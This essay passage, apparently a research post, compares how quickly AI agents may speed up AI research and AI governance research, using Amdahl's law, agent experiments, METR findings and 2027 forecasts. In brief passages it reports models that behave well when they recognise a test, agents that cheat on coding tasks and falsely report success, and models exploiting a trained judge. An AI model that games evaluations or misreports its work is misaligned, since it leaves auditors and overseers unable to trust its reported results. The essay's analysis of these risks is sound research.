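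The critic then argued that a researcher can usually judge whether an AI system is right when it points out a missing idea in a paper, but can't easily confirm its report that nothing is missing. The critic had already seen language models overlook basic confusions in ideas presented to them. A legislator would have the same difficulty with an agent that found no further objections to an audit law.

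Carlsmith replied that AI development has this problem too. A company can test a new model design that an agent suggests, but it can't tell how many better designs the agent failed to think of. The critic broadly agreed, and added that if heavy reinforcement learning doesn't make AI good at conceptual work, it probably won't make AI very good at ordinary science either. The exchange therefore supports the reply for science, but it doesn't settle whether the same commercial pressure would produce good judgement about politics.

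Another participant said that experiments help scientists settle disagreements. Some scientists can see the right answer early, from indirect hints. They then collect more and more direct evidence until the others have to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers can rarely settle an argument this way, so bad ideas can survive, and the people who hold them can rise and hire others who agree. An AI system with excellent political judgement might also be unable to prove to others that it is right.

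### Where OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's figures show agents improving at longer tasks. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

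Agents' performance across types of task doesn't fit a simple division between checkable work and judgement. Agents did well at monitoring training runs, which often means interpreting something odd. They did badly at writing inference code, even though engineers can measure its speed and check its output. The coding tasks may simply have been harder.

OpenAI's success rates may also leave out much of the work that most needs judgement. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. This could exclude tasks such as proposing a research direction, which may not have as clear an outcome as fixing a bug.

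The small share of high-level planning in agents' output fits with people keeping the big decisions for themselves, but the amount of text is a crude measure. A decision to abandon a project might take one paragraph, while the code for the next project might take thousands of lines.

OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become important bottlenecks. A calculation with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 20% of the time spent on a project goes into judgement that only people can supply, and agents do everything else ten times as fast. The project then takes:

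0.2 + 0.8 / 10 = 0.28

or 28% of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if agents did their part instantly, it could go only five times as fast. Missing judgement would limit the speed-up without stopping it.

So far there is little sign of a stall. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises what METR staff found when they examined research at Anthropic in October 2026. They estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the speed-up, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, outsiders can't fully assess these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted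 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Agents still do much worse on companies' real work than benchmark results might suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's benchmark. The estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that real research is much messier than benchmark tasks. That supports the claim that AI research needs more than hill-climbing, although an agent can fail at messy work for reasons other than poor judgement.

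### Two rejected papers

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues shows in more detail what agents lacked. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analysing tables is given data that differs from what it was built for. Each agent had $3,000 for running its underlying model and separate credit for experiments. The human authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, where 1 means "strong reject".

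The agents reviewed the literature competently, and their hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had first considered. They then rejected those hypotheses based on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up. They tested their most ambitious ideas first and abandoned them too early, so each agent ended up with one of its weakest ideas.

The agents also misjudged how much time they had. The agent studying personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It finished with almost two-thirds of its model budget unspent, and the other agent had 59% left. Both could monitor their spending and had instructions to use what remained.

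The agents sent drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools and to a second copy of the model, which saw only the paper itself and a conference review form. The second copy never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of review. It found many of the faults that the human authors later criticised, including the hand-picked examples. But it listed serious faults beside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of collecting better data. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

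Similarly, if an agent writing about audits were told that its evidence on compliance was thin, it might add a sentence about uncertainty instead of looking for a better source.

The reviews offer some hope of training better agents. If AI reviewers can recognise good research more reliably than agents can produce it, companies could use the reviewers' marks as a reward in training. But Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, both bad, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected every paper.

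The team repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and OpenAI's agent software and saw almost all of the same failures, so a fault in one model or one set of tools is a less likely explanation. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Even these specialists partly misjudged which parts of research the agents would find hard. Nine of the 11 who commented on the engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors that they couldn't fix, which didn't happen.

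A later test points in the same direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update on the abilities of public models, included some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure and working out how models might get around it, which takes judgement that both AI developers and governance researchers need.

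### A task that looked uncheckable

Verdicts such as "reject" and "not useful" can hide progress below the passing mark. One example is the August 2026 test of 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, on a single piece of research.

The original experiment tested debate as a way of supervising AI. The judge, a simple program, sees only six pixels of a handwritten digit and has to say which digit it is. Two debaters take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. Each model had to train the judge and program the game. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each model met in each of three attempts.

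GPT-3 soon got lost, and GPT-4 got both the judge and the game wrong. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors. One program left out a minus sign, so the two debaters cooperated instead of competing. Most attempts by GPT-5 and later models substantially reproduced the experiment, including all three by GPT-5.6.

Counting how many of the 14 requirements each attempt met showed steady improvement from GPT-3.5 onwards, whereas recording only success or failure would have shown almost no progress before GPT-5 and then a sudden jump. The same requirements later separated better attempts from worse ones, even though the task would have looked uncheckable in 2023.

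This weakens any claim that agents will never write a good paper because they haven't written one yet. The two rejected papers could have been much better than anything an agent would have written a year earlier. The test helps less with the audit question, because nobody has a finished, correct solution from which to list the requirements, and better attempts might not produce one.

### How far AI research can get without taste

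If trials are cheap enough, agents can make up for poor taste by trying more ideas. Suppose one in five of an expert's proposed changes to a training recipe works, compared with one in 20 of an agent's. (These figures are invented.) The agent needs four times as many trials to find the same number of improvements:

(1/5) / (1/20) = 4

A company might gladly pay for the extra trials if the model is small and the measure of error is reliable. It would be less willing if each trial meant training a very large model, so good taste should still matter for the most expensive decisions. But a state can't run four times as many trials of an audit law, however much it spends.

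Agents have already made progress this way. Kirgis and colleagues list successes such as an automated search that sped up the training of a small language model beyond a human baseline, and programming agents that modified their own code and kept the versions with better test scores. A person chose the goal and the measure in these projects, but choosing them once may be enough for thousands of trials.

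Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the most advanced AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on hill-climbing. If it is mostly hill-climbing, agents could speed it up greatly before they acquire good taste. If the largest gains come from new ideas that only experts recognise as promising, their lack of taste will slow AI research more.

Companies can also rely on their staff for taste, as OpenAI does. A researcher who directs ten agents needs good judgement, but the agents may need very little.

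In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, another commenter pointed out that revenue gives AI developers a further, slower check on their research. A company that pursues the wrong research for a year will eventually see the effect on its revenue, and can usually recover and try again. Much later, chip and electricity output could serve as a similar measure for a whole economy run by AI. Revenue is a crude guide to research, but governance researchers have no comparable measure of whether their work as a whole is doing any good.

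### Would the skill work in politics?

Companies that want agents with research taste will probably train them on experiments. An agent can propose a change to a training recipe, predict the effect and soon find out whether it was right. This is a good way to learn which changes are likely to work, but the agent learns little from it about how to judge whether a senator's threat to block a bill is serious.

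Some of the skill should still be useful outside machine learning. Noticing that an experiment measured the wrong thing is similar to what Straus did when he realised that Claude's county dates no longer showed where voting by mail was universal. An agent that learned to look for such mistakes in machine learning might find them in policy evaluations too. It might also get better at abandoning a line of research that wasn't working.

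Other parts of the audit question have no close counterpart in machine learning. An agent would have to judge how company lawyers will interpret a vague clause, or what cost is acceptable for a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe. The evidence on whether skills carry over to distant subjects is mixed, and most of it comes from small models. The reply is therefore most convincing for the parts of governance that resemble experimental science.

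Commercial pressure extends beyond science. Carlsmith points out that companies also want AI systems that can design products and devise business strategies, and those tasks are closer to policy. A strategy for entering a new market requires guesses about rivals, customers and regulators. But training on the results is difficult, because they can take years to arrive and each company has few examples. A company can eventually see whether its strategy made money, while legislators may never agree on whether an audit law was worth its cost.

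## Whether AI research will outrun governance research

Governance research could be harder to automate than machine-learning research and still keep up well enough. Anyone who concludes that it will fall behind has to accept three further claims:

- Agents will speed up AI development by a larger factor than governance research, even after counting the work that people still do in both.
- The difference will last long enough to matter. If agents with good political judgement arrived a month after agents that could run a laboratory, governance researchers would lose little.
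- Governance researchers need their answers before the capabilities arrive.

### A formula for partial automation

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole job goes when only part of it speeds up. If a share f of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Suppose agents do their part 20 times as fast as people:

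| Share of the work that agents speed up | Overall speed-up | Limit if agents were instant |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |

Suppose agents work 20 times as fast as people and can do 90% of AI research and 50% of governance research. Three months of AI research would then produce what used to take about 21 months, and three months of governance research would produce what used to take about six. Nobody has measured these shares, but under the formula they matter much more than the agents' speed. Doubling that speed would barely help governance research, while raising the agents' share from 50% to 80% would more than double its pace.

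Anthropic reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers there more than twice as productive. That is a large gain, though his lower bound is far below the eightfold increase in code.

The difference between the two fields matters most when there is a deadline. Suppose a dangerous capability is ten years away at the old pace of AI research, and working out how to audit for it would take four years at the old pace of governance research. Without agents, the auditors have six years to spare. With agents:

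- The capability arrives after 10 / 6.9 = 1.45 years, or about 17 months.
- The audit method is ready after 4 / 1.9 = 2.1 years, or about 25 months.

AI research and governance research have both sped up, but the method now comes eight months too late. If agents could speed up 80% of governance research, the method would be ready in just under a year.

The formula ignores the time people spend checking what agents produce. If checking takes an extra 10% of the original time, the 6.9 falls to 4.1 and the 1.9 only to 1.6, so the heavily automated field loses more. But AI researchers can leave much of their checking to programs. The formula also ignores the time that AI researchers, unlike most governance researchers, spend waiting for training runs, which agents can't speed up just by thinking faster.

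More research also doesn't guarantee more progress, because good ideas may get harder to find. Both f and s will change as models improve. Even if the research were instant, officials would still need time to decide on advice and adopt it.

### Lermen's argument about alignment research

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) argues that automation will speed up AI capabilities research much more than alignment research, mainly because capabilities are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the strongest published model scored around 20% in 2024, and several models passed 85% by early 2026. Researchers have no similar score for whether a model avoids deceiving people or seeking power, although they have benchmarks for some narrower alignment problems.

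He adds that a model can behave well because it recognises a test. Claude Mythos Preview mentioned that it was being tested in about 1% of test transcripts, but probes of its internal workings detected such awareness in 29%. Alignment researchers also face conceptual questions, such as what a model should do when it receives conflicting instructions from the people it answers to.

This is good reason to expect a difference, but Lermen doesn't estimate how large it is or give a record of alignment progress to compare with the programming scores. He also says a model can't fake high performance on capability tests. That is too strong, since current agents sometimes cheat on programming tasks and falsely report success.

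He doesn't discuss governance, so applying his argument to it is an inference. His points about scoring and conceptual questions apply to much of the field, including the audit question and the rights of digital beings. His point about models that recognise tests matters mainly for governance work that relies on testing models, and doesn't affect legal questions such as whether a state has the power to require audits. An auditor could approve a dangerous model that behaves well only when it is being tested. A November 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that recent models are getting better at distinguishing alignment tests from capability tests.

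Lermen makes another argument that separates the two fields more sharply. AI research can improve the agents that do AI research. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the agents' current ability C, then:

dC/dt = kC, so C(t) = C₀e^(kt)

Ability then grows exponentially. Governance research has no such loop, because a better audit law doesn't make the next law quicker to design. Governance researchers still benefit from the better models that AI research produces, provided they can use them and the models are good at governance work.

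Lermen acknowledges that the equation assumes slow experiments, scarce hardware and a shortage of new ideas don't limit progress. For growth to stay exponential, the share of AI research that people have to do would also need to keep shrinking. By Amdahl's law, as long as people have to do 10% of the research at their old speed, it can't go more than ten times as fast, however able the agents become.

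### Is AI research already speeding up?

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss (error on held-out text after pretraining) of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, using text from its own codebase. In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

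If these figures are in nats per piece of text, as is usual, the geometric mean probability a model assigns to the correct next piece now rises by about 17% a year (e^0.156 ≈ 1.169), compared with about 2% a year before February.

AI agents may have little to do with this change. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this explanation, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power it couldn't exploit before. If so, the steep fall should level off once the company has caught up.

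Loss is also a poor measure of capability. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Mowshowitz also reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits it used only a small amount of held-out text, however.

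The sudden change doesn't appear in two broader measures of capability, ECI (the Epoch Capabilities Index) and MCI. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how well they use additional output. The day before, Anthropic's chief scientist published the company's loss curve. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

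METR's study of Anthropic offers more direct evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

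METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist proposes one such factor in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same once, in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 change, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic may have begun large-scale training of this kind later than OpenAI. If so, METR's 80% is too high, although the faster pace would still be real.

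AI research does seem to have sped up, and the doubt is mostly about how much of the speed-up AI caused. But as Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It can't show whether agents have improved as quickly at work like governance research, and nobody has made a similar estimate of how fast that field is moving. The argument depends on the difference between the two speed-ups, which is still a guess.

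### The forecasts for 2027

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its predictions because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless AI development is deliberately and substantially slowed. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

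Researchers calculated that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR's figures give a similar result if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in proportional terms (2^0.8 = 1.74). The researchers stress that making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

Several methods gave similar dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
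|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much each point on the Epoch index adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

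The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's study of Anthropic or on what Anthropic and its staff report. An error in those sources would shift several dates together. In the full model's median case, AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the two rejected papers described above, although those came from an older AI model.

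Forecasts can also err in the other direction. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model in the group's forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. In February, a simple model by Kwa in METR's *Notes* predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032. Because such forecasts move by years within months, nobody can use them to work out exactly how long governance researchers have.

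Still, if the forecasts of a 2027 date are right, companies could have handed over AI research to AI before the first compulsory audits under the Illinois law, which begin on January 1, 2028 at the earliest. Researchers who want to shape those audits would have about a year to decide how auditors should examine a company run that way, and no such company yet exists for them to study.

### Automating macrostrategy sooner

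Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes narrowing the gap by speeding up governance research. It argues that people could make AI good at macrostrategy three to six months earlier than it would otherwise be, and that even this could matter a great deal. The suggested uses include designing institutions for digital beings and identifying risks from new technologies.

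Forethought wants a plan for raising the output of macrostrategy research 100-fold. Under the plan, researchers would collect training data, build benchmarks and write scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work. They would create something better than journals and peer review so that AI researchers could build on one another's results. They would also train people to manage the latest models, persuade companies to promise computing power and early access, and prepare to spend far more than $100 million running the models.

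Everything else probably depends on training data. Forethought expects AI's judgement in philosophy and strategy to keep lagging behind skills that are easier to train, partly because the internet contains few examples of excellent strategic thinking and few people can recognise it. It praises the dataset of rated conceptual arguments but thinks training would probably need dozens of times as many human evaluations.

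Collecting thirty times the dataset's current 2,140 ratings, or about 64,000, may be affordable. At 5 to 15 minutes each, they would take between 5,400 and 16,000 hours, which is roughly three to nine years of work for one person or a few months for 30 people. Long policy memos would take longer to rate than short critiques, and finding 30 people with good judgement might be harder than paying them. Even with better ratings, a model could learn to exploit the judge trained on them.

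An earlier start would bring the answers forward by less than three to six months. In the audit example, suppose agents' share of governance research rises from 50% to 80% after a year:

| When the share rises | Audit method ready | Compared with the capability, at 17.4 months |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 18.0 months | Slightly late |
| After 9 months | 16.4 months | One month early |
| After 6 months | 14.8 months | More than two and a half months early |

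Researchers would have done some of the work in those months anyway, at the slower pace, so each month of head start saves only a little over half a month. Even three months is enough in this example, but only because the method would otherwise have missed the deadline by a little. If it were going to be a year late, the plan wouldn't make up the delay.

Forethought doesn't discuss how little human time the 100-fold target would leave for each piece of research. To get 100 times the output from the same number of people, each piece could take at most 1% of the human time it takes now. Someone who spends 100 hours on a study today would have one hour for a similar study, including the time to read it. That might be enough for surveys of existing law, where agents can check quotations and dates. But an hour may not be enough to notice that the whole argument of a proposal for governing digital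 beings rests on a bad assumption.

The promises about computing power address a different problem, unequal access. AI companies can use their newest models for their own research before releasing them. If governance researchers had to wait three months for each model, they would fall further behind even if the models were equally good at AI research and governance research. Reserving computing power and negotiating early access could prevent this, and people can do both now, before anyone knows how to train good judgement.

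### Leaving problems to better AI

Researchers could also reduce the work they have to finish in time by postponing some problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask which problems can wait until better AI can help solve them, and argue that not all of them can.

A problem can safely wait for better AI if that AI will arrive before someone has to decide, nothing irreversible will happen in the meantime, and people will have good reason to trust the AI's answer. The detailed legal rights of digital beings might meet these conditions, at least if companies avoid creating huge numbers of such beings first. The question of how to audit the AI systems that will do the research does not, because somebody has to judge whether those systems are trustworthy before relying on them, and asking them to judge themselves would be circular.

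Postponing a decision sometimes requires early action. Forethought says decisions about resources beyond the solar system could be among the most important ever made, and that early events might settle them. One policy it finds tentatively promising is a moratorium on interstellar travel until people understand how to govern it, or until a fixed date such as 2100. That would leave the hardest questions to later researchers, human or AI, but someone would first have to design the moratorium and work out how to enforce it.

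Waiting can save a lot of work. If half of the four-year audit job could safely wait, researchers working at 1.9 times the old pace would finish the rest in less than 13 months, before the capability arrived. Deciding which half could wait would take judgement, and a mistake might not become obvious until it was too late to correct.

If AI remains bad at strategy for several years after it becomes excellent at AI research, problems that people postponed could pile up. Someone who expects judgement to follow soon after technical skill should postpone much more than someone who expects a long delay. The evidence on how skills carry over between fields doesn't settle which of them is right.

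### Slowing AI development

The remaining option is to give researchers more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, and that no security or safety incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race in which leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

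Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that Anthropic's delay of one training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its staff and agents can keep finding improvements to use when the run begins. Lifland thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect.

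Other measures would do more:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait before using each new model for capabilities research | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei proposes the longer one as law. The estimates assume that the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The estimates come from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasting model had just underestimated how fast AI research was speeding up. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for planning around a particular date.

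In the audit example, two extra months wouldn't be enough. Researchers working at 1.9 times the old pace would do nearly four months of old-pace work in that time, but they were eight calendar months late.

Besides giving governance researchers more time, a waiting period could narrow the difference between the two speed-ups, which this sum doesn't include. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later models, but the rule wouldn't prevent anyone from using the new model for governance research. If companies gave outside researchers access during the wait, those researchers would have better tools than the people developing the next model.

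Companies can also move researchers between fields. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a reader pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of its researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The move could help alignment research more than the six-week delay, but it does little directly for people who work on laws and institutions.

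Supporters of slowing down disagree about how far to go. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, because it would give up great benefits and authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. If he's right, a delay of a few months would mainly help as a step towards an agreement.

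A slowdown also needs governance research, because someone has to decide what to limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company set limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

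Loss is easy to measure, so agents could help a good deal with the technical side of such a limit. But a company that kept its loss just below the limit could still make a model much more capable through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Governance researchers have few quick ways to test whether a limit leaves this kind of loophole.

### A few good answers in time

Governance research might not have to keep up with AI research. A legislature doesn't need a new theory for every new model, and a thousand more memos about audits could easily be less useful than one good design for an audit law. On this view, governance researchers need to find a few good answers soon enough, and comparing their output with that of AI researchers is a mistake.

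The deadline example supports part of this. The governance researchers would finish in time if their job took less than 28% as long as the AI research at the old pace (1.9 / 6.9 = 0.28). With the capability ten years away, they could finish a job that takes about two years and nine months. The volume of AI research could therefore far exceed that of governance research, and the governance researchers could still finish in time.

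Some answers can also last through a lot of technical change. The Illinois Act doesn't name any models, and its threshold of 10^26 computing operations will also cover systems nobody has designed yet. Its requirement that auditors get access to the material they reasonably need should stay useful as models change.

The law's computing threshold could go out of date quickly. Lermen cites a 2024 estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model two years later with an eighth of the computing, or about 1.25 × 10^25 operations. The largest companies would probably still exceed the threshold, because they keep training bigger models. But a large company that trained only smaller, equally dangerous models could fall outside the law. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from five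 to fourteen months, and a recent speed-up in AI research would make the threshold go out of date sooner.

Slow governance research is a bigger problem the more often new AI capabilities make old answers obsolete. If this happens rarely, researchers can concentrate on a few lasting rules and leave many details for better AI to work out. If a new model overturns the assumptions behind an audit method every six months, researchers have to keep producing new answers, so their pace matters.

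Needing fewer answers also doesn't make each one easier to find. Legislators can't test a thousand proposals the way AI companies test training recipes, so they benefit less from having more proposals and suffer more from a shortage of good judgement. They can limit the harm from some mistakes by requiring regular reviews, as Illinois does with its annual reports. But the first report is due by January 1, 2029, more than a year after the AI Futures Project expects AI researchers to have overtaken human ones.
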